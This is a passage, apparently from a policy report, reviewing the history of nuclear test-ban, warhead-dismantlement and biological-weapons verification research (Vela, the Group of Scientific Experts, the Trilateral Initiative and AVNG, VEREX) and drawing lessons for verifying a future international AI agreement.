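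The most expensive mistake may have been about the 4.75 threshold. In March 1960 the Soviet Union accepted a treaty that would ban underground tests above that magnitude, but it offered no inspection quota and wanted a moratorium on smaller tests. American experts thought the threshold would permit explosions of up to about 19 kilotons. That was roughly true of their formula for Nevada, but the rock at the later Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits seismic waves much better. The formula that seismologists eventually found for that site is

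*M* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*,

which gives only 2.5 kilotons at magnitude 4.75. The proposed treaty would have restricted Soviet testing almost eight times more tightly than Washington believed.

Earlier research could have corrected some of the errors cheaply. The American estimate of 100 shallow Soviet earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 was extrapolated from records for 1932 and 1936, and newer records reduced it to about 40 without the need for a nuclear explosion. In January 1959 the Berkner panel had recommended using surface waves, which later became the basis of the best method for identifying explosions, because explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes of similar size. Seismologists published strong evidence for this only in 1963 and later, too late to affect the talks.

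Seismologists could make other discoveries only by studying explosions, and no contained underground test took place before September 1957. The biggest improvements came after the treaty, when seismologists could practise on the underground tests it allowed. If Vela had begun five years earlier, its researchers would have found the errors in the earthquake counts but probably not the difference between Nevada and Kazakhstan.

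Even a correct result could be rejected if the other side did not trust it. In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and reported a signal as strong as that of a 5-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. This was an early clue that Soviet rock carried seismic signals better than Nevada rock. Latter refused to accept the report without supporting details. Shared instruments at the site might have settled the question, which is a reason to do research jointly as well as early.

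Opponents of the ban could also cite new findings, including some from Vela's own experiments. After Gnome, a 3-kiloton American test in a salt bed in December 1961, seismologists calculated that the explosion was about 130 km deep, but the bomb had been at about 350 metres. Under the inspection rules the Soviet Union had proposed, they would have classified the test as an earthquake.

The cavity theory did more lasting damage because it was much easier to propose than to test. Chemical explosions in 1960 confirmed that a cavity muffles the seismic signal but suggested a factor below 300, and the Berkner panel had thought a factor of ten more likely in practice. A later project planned a cavity for an explosion of only 0.1 kilotons, at a cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting to dig. According to Corden, a National Research Council committee concluded in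 2012 that a country cheating with a cavity would have to stay below 1 kiloton to keep the risk of detection under 10 per cent. Opponents of a treaty could therefore use the theory for years before supporters had a practical answer. An earlier start would have helped most with this kind of problem, because scientists could have tested the idea before it became a reason to reject a treaty.

Politics might still have defeated a full ban. Richards and Zavales doubt that Congress would have supported one even if the two governments had agreed on a number of inspections. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the limited treaty only on condition that extensive underground testing continue. Research before 1958 would have had a better chance of saving the threshold treaty of 1960, when the governments were closer to agreement and the technical errors were largest.

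### Who decides what is adequate

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990) that judging whether verification is good enough is itself a political problem. Governments reach agreement when the important players at home and abroad want the treaty and think workable checks won't be too burdensome. Opponents can make the real difficulties worse by insisting on checks that the other side is sure to reject.

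Kennedy's policy on space weapons supports this view. American officials unanimously advised against a ban, partly because no one could detect a nuclear weapon already in orbit. Kennedy rejected their advice, and in July 1962 he questioned whether the United States had to insist on inspection at all, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). A month later his negotiators still demanded inspections for underground tests. How much verification the government required depended partly on how much it wanted the agreement and how much harm it thought a violation would do.

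Standards can also rise as instruments improve. Corden observes that American assessments of "effective" verification have required detecting weaker and weaker signals, as critics of a ban worried about ever smaller tests. When the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, monitoring was far better than the United States had wanted in 1963, but whether it was good enough was still one of the main disputes.

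Science still matters under Gallagher's argument, because a government that wants a treaty needs some evidence to defend it, and in 1959 Eisenhower had very little. But research can only narrow the range of reasonable disagreement. With an AI treaty, the same kind of disagreement would arise over how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, and how quickly.

### Could better monitoring make agreement harder?

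Daley applies Gallagher's argument to AI and adds a feedback loop:

1. A government fears that monitoring data will reveal secrets as well as violations, so it restricts access.
2. The restrictions leave the other side less certain that it is complying.
3. Domestic opponents use that uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. Meeting the higher standard requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

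Better AI can speed this up, because a system that is good at finding violations in the data is also good at finding other information in it. A series of routine attestations might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. The same attestations might reveal when the next model is due if they are combined with satellite images and data on power use and hiring. The inspected government also has to worry about what future AI could extract from data that its rival has stored.

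The test ban talks are mixed evidence for the loop. Fear of spying kept the Soviet offer low, and doubts about compliance kept the American demand above it. But as the science improved, the Americans cut their demand from 20 inspections to seven. Seismic waves cross borders, so better seismology let each side learn more without entering the other's territory. Most evidence about AI training is inside the data centre, next to the secrets, so better analysis of it is more likely to frighten the host. Daley's warning therefore applies most strongly to methods that send detailed logs to a rival, and much less to zero-knowledge proofs or an isolated room that releases only a short result.

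Daley calls his main remedy filterability. Designers should be able to separate the answer about compliance from everything else in the data, and the inspected side should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Testers would measure how much leaks when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with other sources. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but Daley thinks no one has yet shown that a whole system could withstand a state.

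He also wants researchers to test whether the doubts are justified. They would agree in advance on what a cheat could do, disclose who funds them, have others repeat the work and publish ranges of uncertainty. A panel that both sides trust could handle the sensitive parts without publishing instructions for evasion. In 1959, such work might have replaced an argument over a theoretical factor of 300 with an estimate of what a country could dig in practice and how much it would cost.

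The 1959 meeting also supports Daley's call for early joint testing, since each delegation arrived already defending its government's position. His own example is the later Group of Scientific Experts, which tested methods jointly for two decades before the comprehensive treaty. He thinks two decades is too long for AI, so he proposes short rounds of testing that researchers can revise as the technology changes. He expects this to slow the feedback loop but not stop it.

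## The Group of Scientific Experts, 1976 to 1996

In 1976, thirteen years after the Limited Test Ban Treaty, American and Soviet seismologists in the Group of Scientific Experts began working together on a network to monitor underground tests, although no treaty existed that would use it. When governments negotiated a comprehensive ban between 1994 and 1996, they adopted much of the network's design. The group's work is the best precedent for starting verification research early.

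### A standing group with a technical job

The idea for the Group of Scientific Experts came from two young researchers at Sweden's defence research institute, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson. In July 1973 seismologists met at the Geneva forum now called the Conference on Disarmament, as they had done occasionally since 1958. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), the two researchers concluded that such meetings would never lead to concrete results, and that experts needed to work continuously under a mandate from governments. Sweden proposed a permanent group, and the conference created it on 22 July 1976.

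The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held talks on a comprehensive test ban between 1976 and 1979, so when the group began, there was something close to a demand from negotiators for its work. The talks ended without a treaty, and the group continued for about fifteen years while nobody was negotiating one.

The conference asked the group to specify a global network of seismic stations, a way of sending their data, and centres to analyse it. The group's terms of reference, in force since 1979 and reprinted in its report to the Conference on Disarmament (1984), covered the design of the system, plans for testing it and a review of national research. They did not include the terms of a ban. The legal provisions would be set by a treaty, and each state would judge for itself whether a suspicious tremor was a violation. In March 1986 some delegations objected to this separation, arguing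 that the group's work was "organically linked" to progress on a treaty, while others replied that such matters were outside the group's responsibilities, according to the Conference on Disarmament (1986).

Experts from 27 countries took part in the first two years, including the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and all six of its Warsaw Pact allies. Of the seven Warsaw Pact countries, only Romania attended the first session. But China was only an observer in the early 1980s, and France does not appear in the lists of participants for 1984 or 1991.

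The group presented its first design in March 1978, after less than two years. More than 50 stations would send data to international centres over the network that weather services use to exchange messages. Each station would routinely report 8 measurements for a weak event and 52 for a strong one, including basic readings such as when a wave arrived and how strong it was. It would send the waveform, the full recording of the ground's movement, only on request. This suited the technology of the time, since a telex line carried about 80 bits a second.

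### Three full-scale tests

The group tested its design in three large experiments, each called a Group of Scientific Experts' Technical Test (GSETT). The main facts come from Ringdal and colleagues. Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary for all twenty years.

| | GSETT-1 | GSETT-2 | GSETT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | October–December 1984 | April–June 1991 | January 1995 to early 2000 |
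| Countries | 37 | 34 | 60 by the end |
| Seismic stations | 75 | 60 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary by the end |
| Data | Basic readings | Basic readings and waveforms | Continuous waveforms from primary stations, and waveforms on request from auxiliary ones |
| Main links | Weather-message network | The same network, plus computer and satellite links | Modern links to a single centre |
| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (Virginia) | The same three and Canberra | Arlington |

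GSETT-1 mainly tested whether messages would get through, and in many parts of the world they arrived without distortion. The stations' equipment was a bigger problem, because countries had been slow to adopt common standards and the data centres had to cope with many kinds of instrument. The test showed that both equipment and standardisation needed more work.

The most important change afterwards was the routine exchange of waveforms. With only basic readings, an analyst elsewhere can't check whether a station read its recording correctly. Waveforms also give better depth estimates, which matter because a tremor that starts far below any possible borehole must be an earthquake. The Soviet Union and its allies had preferred to move in small steps. In July 1986, the year after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, the Soviet ambassador proposed sending waveforms to the international centres. Soviet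 experts also began attending workshops outside Geneva again, and by 1989 the group had redesigned the system.

GSETT-2 tested the new design for 42 days. More than 100 people at national centres sent about 500 megabytes of data, which would have taken one telex line about 19 months. As the group told the Conference on Disarmament (1991), many parts worked well, but the results also revealed serious weaknesses:

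- About 20 per cent of the 65,000 reported signals arrived after the deadline.
- The centres could not match more than half of the signals to any event.
- Only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins appeared on all four centres' lists.
- About half of the stations were in or near Europe, so the network picked up many European quarry blasts but covered Africa and South America poorly.
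- Final bulletins were usually a day or two behind their seven-day schedule, and a few were more than two weeks late.

The four centres disagreed during a test, which gave the group a reason to redesign the system. If they had disagreed this much during a dispute over a treaty, each government could have chosen the list that suited it. The group decided on a single international centre and a network chosen for the purpose. The network's primary stations sent data continuously, and its auxiliary stations helped locate events.

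It also needed better software for matching signals to events. The 1991 network reported about 1,500 signals a day, and existing programs started from a trial location and searched through combinations of signals that might fit. Two Norwegian seismologists had developed a simpler method in 1989:

1. Cover the Earth with a grid. The global version had 2,562 points.
2. For each point, work out when waves from an event there would reach each station.
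3. Count the signals that arrived at about the right times.
4. If enough stations agree, record an event at that point.

GSETT-3 used an extended version of this method. It began while negotiators were already at work and was close to a rehearsal of the real system. Its centre in Arlington had about 50 full-time staff and cost the United States an estimated $30 million a year. By the end, its bulletins had listed 99,212 events, more than 50 a day. Recruiting stations was still difficult. A 1994 plan called for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations, but the final network was 15 primary stations short.

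### What went into the treaty

The conference agreed in August 1993 to negotiate a ban. Talks ran from 1994 to August 1996, and the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996, by 158 votes to 3. The same forum had spent 1980 to 1992 negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. Comparing the two overstates how much time the seismologists' preparation saved, since most of those twelve years fell during the Cold War, but less than three years is fast for a treaty with such elaborate verification.

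The negotiators took several parts of the system directly from the group:

- They chose the 50 primary seismic stations largely from those in GSETT-3.
- They made small changes to the group's proposal for auxiliary stations and settled on 120. NORSAR's *Recommendation on Auxiliary Seismic Stations for the IMS Network* (1995) reproduces a planning paper for the session that drew up this proposal.
- They adopted the single data centre, which later received the Arlington centre's software.
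- They left the final judgement to governments. The centre reports events and filters out those that look natural, but does not accuse anyone of testing.

The group had done most of *R* and much of *C* for the seismic network before the window opened, but little of *D*. The treaty organisation in Vienna certified its first station only in 2000, and by November 2021 it had certified 303 of 337 facilities. Negotiators had accepted a tested design and a working prototype, so installation did not have to fit inside the window. An AI agreement could work the same way if governments were willing to sign before the equipment was installed. Signing early was easier for a test ban, because the major powers already had their own instruments and GSETT-3 kept running in the meantime.

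### The networks it had not developed

Of the treaty's 321 monitoring stations, 151 use methods that the group had not worked on. Eighty detect radioactive particles or gases, 60 detect very low-pitched sound in the air, and 11 detect sound waves in the oceans. Countries had shared little knowledge of these methods. In late 1994 the negotiators set up a separate expert group under Peter Marshall, a British seismologist, which first had to agree on what each method could achieve. Marshall's group finished in time for the treaty in 1996.

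This counts against the claim that verification needs decades of joint preparation. But the late starters had advantages. Their basic methods were old, and the 1958 experts had already approved them. Marshall's group included many members of the Group of Scientific Experts and modelled the other networks on the seismic one. The Arlington centre began with seismic data and added the rest later, so nobody had to build a second system.

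The negotiators were more likely to leave out methods with which countries had less shared experience. They considered monitoring by satellite, by optical sensors and by detecting the electromagnetic pulse of an explosion. They rejected a dedicated satellite system mainly because of its cost, but the other two methods attracted little interest because too few countries knew enough about them. Some equipment for the chosen networks also took longer to finish. At the station on Svalbard, the particle detector was certified in 2003 and the gas detector in 2012. Such a delay would be expected when a treaty adopts a method before engineers have perfected it, though one station is weak evidence.

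### Why its leaders think it worked

The group's former leaders credit four conditions above all. It was officially based at the conference, which connected it to the politicians who might use its work. It had long mandates, and in August 1991, after 24 sessions, it was still working under the terms of 1979. It managed itself, choosing its own leaders and dividing the work among study groups. Scientific institutes in many countries contributed staff, stations and research, including more than 200 papers for the 1984 report alone.

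These explanations are plausible, but they come from people who helped run the group, and there is no similar group without these conditions for comparison. Relying on national contributions also left coverage uneven. Rich countries near Europe had plenty of good stations, while the group complained in 1984 and again in 1991 that there were too few in Africa and South America.

The United States was the main funder of the Norwegian research, including work on a small, cheap type of array that became a model for other countries. Soviet and Chinese experts visited the array in the 1980s. Like Vela and chip tracking, this research did not depend on active treaty talks.

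Some of this national research answered old objections to a ban. According to NORSAR (1987), the Norwegian seismological institute, the 1958 experts had worried that a country might hide a test in the tremors of an earthquake. The worry was theoretical until 1979, when a Norwegian instrument recorded a magnitude 5.8 earthquake in Kamchatka and, a minute later, a Soviet explosion of less than a kiloton in Kazakhstan. At the usual frequencies the earthquake hid the explosion, but at higher frequencies the explosion was obvious. Ringdal and colleagues think this effectively ruled out hiding a test in an earthquake. That may be a little strong, since Kamchatka is thousands of kilometres from Kazakhstan and a nearby earthquake would be harder to filter out.

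Ringdal and colleagues add that the members had come to trust each other, so they settled most questions about GSETT-3 easily. The subject probably helped too, because earthquakes supplied free practice data every day and governments could share most of the recordings without exposing military secrets. A record of how a company trained its best AI model is far more sensitive. Researchers could practise on models whose code and weights are already public, but the companies and governments with the most to hide would learn less from such tests about whether their own secrets were safe.

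The United Nations' *Final report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023) discusses using the model again by setting up a group of scientific and technical experts for nuclear disarmament.

### A known rule and twenty years

The seismologists had a large advantage over AI researchers. They had a much better idea which rule their tools would serve, because governments had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests since the 1950s. Some details were uncertain. The 1979 terms left nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation, to a separate protocol, but the final treaty banned those as well. Negotiators also considered allowing very small tests before settling on a complete ban. Neither choice made the group's design obsolete, because any version of the treaty would have needed a network that could detect and locate small underground explosions.

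The group also had twenty years, which AI researchers probably do not have, though it may not have needed that long. It produced the basic design in under two years, and much of the later work was updating it as computers improved and waiting for politics to change. The network now sends about 36 gigabytes a day, some 70 times as much as all participants sent during the whole of GSETT-2. If the group had started in 1986, when Soviet policy changed, it might have reached a similar design by 1994, though with less time to build trust. The case therefore supports starting several years early more clearly than starting decades early.

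### Research as a cause of the treaty

The research did not create the political opening. The group had a design in 1978 and a fairly successful test in 1984, but governments began negotiations only after the Cold War ended. The Soviet Union had declared a halt to testing in 1990, and the United States and Britain had followed in 1992. Politics also affected the research, since the exchange of waveforms depended on Soviet consent. In the formula for when research is worthwhile, the group probably did little to raise *p*, the chance of an opening.

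The group's work had a better chance of raising *q*, the odds that an opening ends in a working agreement. Underground tests had been the hardest part of verification since 1958, and the group gave negotiators a nearly finished solution in 1994. Speed may have mattered too. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Another five years spent designing a seismic network would have pushed the talks past both events. But the quick work on the other three networks suggests that negotiators might have accepted a less thoroughly tested seismic system if they had wanted a treaty badly enough.

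The negotiators' hardest remaining disputes had little to do with seismology. India wanted a timetable for nuclear disarmament and, when it did not get one, refused to let the treaty list any monitoring stations on its territory. The negotiators also decided that the treaty could enter into force only after 44 named countries had ratified it, which gave each of them a veto. Eight of those countries had not ratified it by 2021, and the treaty is still not in force.

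The treaty has not entered into force, so nobody can use its procedure for sending inspectors to a suspicious site. The monitoring network already operates, however, and it detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

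## Verification work that no treaty used: warheads and biological weapons

The seismologists' network became part of a treaty. Two other verification efforts of the 1990s also identified methods that their participants considered useful, but no treaty has used those methods. In one, the United States and Russia looked for a way to show that surplus plutonium would never return to their weapons. In the other, government experts studied how to check compliance with the ban on biological weapons.

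### Measuring plutonium without revealing a design

In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began the Trilateral Initiative so that the Agency could monitor plutonium and enriched uranium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons. Earlier arrangements were voluntary. According to Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative*, the United States had placed two tonnes of plutonium under IAEA monitoring in 1993 but could have withdrawn it at will. Shea ran the Agency's office for the project throughout.

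Much of the surplus was still in the shape of weapon components. IAEA inspectors normally record the mass and composition of nuclear material, which could reveal part of a warhead's design if the material is its core. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others build such weapons, so even a willing government could not simply show inspectors the data.

The parties decided early on not to try to establish that a component came from a warhead, because doing so would have revealed much more information. This made the technical problem manageable, but it meant that a country could have submitted spare plutonium while keeping every warhead it had.

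The experts first looked for an instrument that could measure a component freely without picking up anything secret. They found none, so they turned to an information barrier, which is equipment that measures something secret and shows the inspector only a yes or a no. Theirs would answer three questions:

1. Does the container hold plutonium?
2. Is it weapons-grade, with at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240?
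3. Is there more of it than an agreed minimum?

The barrier needs two instruments. A gamma-ray detector identifies each isotope by the energies of its radiation, which answers the first two questions. A neutron counter estimates the amount of plutonium-240, whose atoms often split by themselves and release neutrons in bursts. Dividing that amount by plutonium-240's share of the plutonium gives the total plutonium mass.

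Counting neutrons alone would not be enough to measure how much plutonium an object contains. *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, describes one test source with 2 kg of plutonium, of which 8.65 per cent is plutonium-240, and another with 1 kg, of which 17.2 per cent is plutonium-240. They contain 173 and 172 grams of the isotope, so a neutron counter would have trouble telling them apart, although the first has twice as much plutonium.

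### Trusting the box

An information barrier lets the inspector see only the lights on the box, so the inspector would not notice if someone had wired it to show green every time. In *AVNG Authentication Features*, Thron, MacArthur and colleagues describe two requirements that seem to conflict. No secret may get out, and the monitoring side must have confidence in the measurement. Meeting the second requirement is called authentication. Both the host and the inspector want to be the last to examine the box before it measures a weapon component.

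The working group considered two main solutions. In one, the Agency would build the equipment and the host government would examine it. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo report in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* that this examination might take 18 months. Mayhew writes in *Verification Is Possible* that a government that found something it disliked might also refuse to explain the problem or to return the equipment.

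The working group preferred to have the host build several copies. The Agency would take some away to examine and put seals on the rest. Suppose the host built ten and rigged five of them. If the Agency examined three at random, the chance of its picking only honest ones would be

5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 = 1/12,

or about 8 per cent. The method works only if the examiners can recognise a rigged machine, which is the same difficulty that a treaty would face with AI chips.

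In its final report in 2002, the group said it had found "no technical problem" that would prevent verification. Cliff and colleagues nevertheless list authentication among the questions still open then. The two statements are compatible if the group meant that a solution existed in principle. The parties had agreed to design, build and test the equipment jointly but had not yet done so.

They also had not settled what should happen after a red light. A failed measurement might mean cheating or a faulty detector, and it would cast doubt on every other container in the store. They had not agreed on who would pay, though an unofficial estimate put the cost at $10 million a year, which was small for either government. They also had not agreed on how thoroughly plutonium had to be diluted or mixed with waste before monitoring could stop.

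### The end of the talks and the test in Sarov

A year before the project ended, it seemed to be on course. The IAEA (2001) reported that engineers had demonstrated a prototype in the United States and that the parties were considering specific storage sites in both countries. The American and Russian ministers planned to meet the Agency's head again in September 2002 to oversee "implementation". By then the Bush and Putin administrations had decided to stop. They declared the study a success and told their experts to discuss further cooperation, but the three parties never resumed the work.

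Changes of government were one reason. The Bush administration did not support the international disarmament agenda that included the project, and Putin's was less interested than Yeltsin's had been. A separate American–Russian agreement in 2000 on disposing of plutonium had also drawn attention away from the project.

The two countries also disagreed about what to submit. The United States planned to submit whole warhead cores and wanted Russia to submit similar amounts in similar forms, while Russia wanted to melt its cores into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA asked Moscow for permission to negotiate an agreement and did not get it.

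Scientists at the two countries' weapons laboratories continued without the Agency. The United States paid for the final system, and the Russian laboratory in Sarov built it (Smith and MacArthur 2019, *AVNG*). The system, named AVNG for its neutron and gamma-ray measurements, filled a shielded room and had two modes. In secure mode it showed only coloured lights. In open mode, which worked only with containers marked as holding unclassified material, it also displayed the full measurements so that inspectors could test it on plutonium they already knew about.

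The laboratories demonstrated AVNG over three days in June 2009. The American observers were not allowed into the secure area, so they sat in a conference room, followed the work by telephone and watched a video of it each afternoon. To make sure the video was genuine, they gave the Russian operators unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in the film. They also asked the operators to wave at particular moments and chose one of the sources to be measured.

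The correct answers were:

| Source | Plutonium? | Weapons-grade? | More than 2 kg? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg, plutonium-240 to 239 ratio of 0.07 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3.5 kg, ratio of 0.07 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 kg, ratio of 0.25 | Yes | No | No |
| Imitation made from other radioactive elements | No | – | – |

AVNG got every one right. It also shut itself down when the operators opened a door in secure mode or cut the power.

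The test was fairly easy, though, because all three plutonium sources were well away from the limits. The laboratories had made a fourth, with 2 kg of plutonium and a ratio of 0.10, which lay on both limits, but Kondratov and colleagues describe no measurement of it during the three days. The only secure-mode measurement was of known plutonium in a container that the operators had altered to look like a secret one. The demonstration therefore showed that the barrier could work, but the IAEA would still have had to authenticate it. That might have been slow, since AVNG relied more on software to protect secrets than earlier American systems did, and examiners have more to check in software.

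### Mayhew's catch-22

Mayhew draws a general lesson from this history:

1. When governments do not want an agreement, nobody does the technical work for one.
2. When governments do want one, there is no method ready.
3. By the time researchers have finished, the governments may have lost interest.

Mayhew proposes that laboratories keep working together whatever the political climate. This is close to the argument from lead times, and the dates seem to fit it. Governments supported the Trilateral Initiative for about five years, but the complete system in Sarov was ready only after thirteen. Some of that delay came from the loss of urgency after 2002, so thirteen years is a poor estimate of how long the work needed.

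Yet the two countries probably didn't stop mainly because the machine was unfinished. Shea writes that by November 2001 they were close to agreeing on a model for the legal agreements. If they had wanted to go ahead, they could have spent another year or two on the equipment, or signed first and completed it afterward, as the test-ban negotiators had done with much of their network.

Later events are stronger evidence. The United States and Russia had a working prototype of AVNG in 2009 and signed the New START arms treaty in 2010. That treaty limited deployed weapons but did not require either country to dismantle warheads under inspection, so AVNG was not needed to verify it. *IAEA Verification of Fissile Material in Support of Nuclear Disarmament* (Rockwood and Shea, 2015) offered the framework to any nuclear-armed state willing to settle the final details. Having the technology ready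 removed one excuse for not making an agreement, but it did not make states want one.

Mayhew also blames the project's status as a feasibility study. That status may have made the project easier to fund, because neither government had to promise anything, but it also let the governments end the work by announcing that the study was complete. An AI verification programme with no commitment beyond research would be just as easy to close.

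### Warhead research since 2002

Britain had started its own programme in 1998. Scientists at its Atomic Weapons Establishment measured radiation from three types of British warhead, including the Trident warhead then in service. They found that simple instruments could detect nuclear material from outside, though often only within a few metres. Someone with the raw measurements might also be able to work out parts of the design, which confirmed the need for an information barrier. In 2002 the scientists held a mock inspection inside a warhead assembly area. It disrupted the site considerably, but they concluded that foreign inspectors without security clearance could have some access if the hosts managed it carefully.

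Norway joined the research in 2007, and the project became the first of its kind between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. The UK–Norway Initiative studied whether inspectors from a non-nuclear country could gain confidence in a dismantlement they were not allowed to watch. In its main exercise the two countries swapped roles. Norway played a nuclear power dismantling a mock weapon with a radioactive cobalt source inside, and the British team played the inspectors. Using cobalt let everyone take part without exposing a real design. The two countries also developed an information barrier together, which is one way to settle who should build the device.

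In 2014 the US government and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation, set up a larger group, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV). More than 25 countries have taken part. Its experts divided the life of a warhead, from deployment to the disposal of its parts, into 14 steps and worked out what inspectors might check at each. They have since practised some of the checks in exercises. Russia and China attended early meetings as observers but did not become full partners, so the work has done little to win the confidence of the two governments the United States would most need to convince.

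These projects have produced prototypes, procedures and people who know how to use them, but no agreed standard of proof, and it is hard to see how they could produce one. Persbo and Bjørningstad point out in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that it is difficult to say what verification will involve without a particular treaty in mind. Inspectors need access to one production line to verify that a country has dismantled one declared warhead, but they may need access to much of its weapons complex to verify that it has no warheads left. Without a negotiation nobody has to choose between these aims, so researchers develop general methods and leave the most contentious decisions open.

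Verification researchers also keep recommending things that no government has much reason to buy yet. Persbo and Bjørningstad suggest building dismantlement plants specially for inspection, with inspectors checking the structure during construction. A decade earlier, an American government study had found advantages in a dedicated plant. Such a plant could save years if a treaty came, but until then it would be an expensive duplicate of a facility that already works. The mutually trusted data centre would also be an expensive duplicate until there was a treaty.

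### VEREX and the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It created no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining, as Russia acknowledged in 1992.

In 1991 the member states set up VEREX, a committee of government experts, to "identify and examine potential verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint". The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 measures. Some could work from a distance, such as monitoring scientific publications or taking satellite images. Eight required work on site:

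- interviewing staff;
- looking around the facility;
- identifying important equipment;
- auditing records;
- taking samples;
- examining staff medically;
- monitoring continuously with instruments;
- monitoring continuously with resident inspectors.

The experts judged each measure by how much it could reveal, whether it could distinguish forbidden work from permitted work, what it would cost, and how it would affect research and company secrets. In their September 1993 report, they concluded that some of the measures would strengthen the convention and could be "useful to varying degrees in enhancing confidence" that states were complying. This conclusion is modest, because a measure can increase confidence without being likely to catch a state determined to cheat.

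The convention is hard to verify partly because it forbids dangerous organisms only in types and quantities that peaceful or protective purposes can't justify. A laboratory that keeps anthrax may be developing a vaccine, so inspectors who find some have to judge why it is there, which no instrument can measure.

Measuring quantities doesn't help much either. Persbo and Bjørningstad note that a declared stock of nuclear material stays roughly the same size because it is inorganic. Bacteria multiply, so a small legitimate culture can become a large stock. The finished weights of an AI model are similar, since anyone who has them can copy them.

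In 1994 the member states began turning the study into a legally binding protocol. The negotiating group held 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. The protocol would have created an international organisation to visit declared facilities regularly and investigate suspicious ones. In March 2001 the chairman circulated a 210-page compromise text. That July the Bush administration rejected the text and the approach behind it, arguing that the protocol would not improve compliance and would harm American security and business. The talks then collapsed. Critics, including the biologist Matthew Meselson, thought the decision undermined the effort to stop the spread of biological weapons.

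The disputes had different causes:

| Dispute | Cause | Could research have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether visits could tell a weapons programme from legitimate work | Mainly technical, but made worse by a rule based on purpose | Partly, by testing how often inspectors would be right |
| Protection of company secrets | Technical and political | Yes, with methods that reveal less |
| Access to biodefence laboratories, which study weapons agents in order to protect against them | Technical and political | A little |
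| Export controls, which some developing countries wanted to relax in return for accepting inspections | Political | No |
| Opposition of the new US government to the approach | Mainly political, though it cited technical weaknesses | Probably not |

In December 2022 the member states returned to the subject and set up a working group on strengthening the convention, whose topics included compliance and verification. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention and would pioneer an AI system for verifying it. This was a striking change from the US position in 2001, but the speech did not amount to a design for such a system. In August 2026 Daley wrote that the convention still lacked a standing verification regime.

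Anyone who takes up VEREX's work now will have to update much of it. The experts compiled their list before gene sequencing became cheap and before AI could help analyse samples and records, so some measures that looked weak in 1993 may now be stronger. Making dangerous organisms has also become easier. Research done thirty years before a treaty may therefore save less time than its supporters expect.

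### Secrets and civilian industry

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a general explanation for the shortage of verified treaties. An inspection that shows whether a country is cheating may also reveal military weaknesses. In their model, one state might arm in secret and another wants to monitor it. Call the least access that would deter cheating *a*, and the most access that the inspected state can safely allow *b*. A treaty with inspections is possible only if

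*a* ≤ *b*.

The minimum, *a*, is higher when a country could arm quickly or would gain a lot by arming, and when the weapon is easy to mistake for something innocent. The maximum, *b*, is lower when the inspected site contains other secrets. If inspectors could learn enough to make an attack or an arms build-up attractive, the inspected state would have good reason to keep them out even if it were obeying the treaty. Coe and Vaynman argue that this happened in Iraq before the 2003 war. Iraq had given up its banned weapons but obstructed visits to presidential palaces and security offices, where inspectors could have learned how to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

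Negotiators can sometimes change *b* by redesigning the inspections. In talks with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. In the second round it proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing how other missiles worked. The two countries signed a treaty in 1987. The sensor served much the same purpose as AVNG, and negotiators adopted it because they already wanted the treaty.

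This trade-off is severe for warheads. Cliff and colleagues describe an American study of 1996–97 that rated four ways to monitor dismantlement. Watching the work directly and exchanging secret data gave high confidence, but the study rated the risk of losing secrets as high and the chance of negotiating such access as low. The least intrusive option without secret data was much easier to negotiate but gave low confidence. An information barrier was meant to avoid this choice.

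Coe and Vaynman's model does not explain why nobody used AVNG. They conclude that a deal will always be possible if monitoring reveals no secrets, because both sides save the cost of an arms race. But the United States and Russia already had far more plutonium than they wanted, so monitoring the surplus would have reassured other countries without saving either government much. The two governments' indifference was a bigger obstacle than the model allows for, and an AI treaty could face the same problem if one government expects little benefit from it.

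Biological weapons have an additional difficulty, which Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to isolate in *Dual Use Deception*. They examined 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases. For each, they assessed how easy it is to tell the military version from the civilian one, which affects how closely inspectors have to look. They also assessed how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, which affects how many other secrets inspectors might find.

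| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles after 1970: best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Production of nuclear material: intrusive inspections of a narrow activity | Biotechnology since 1953, drones, cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

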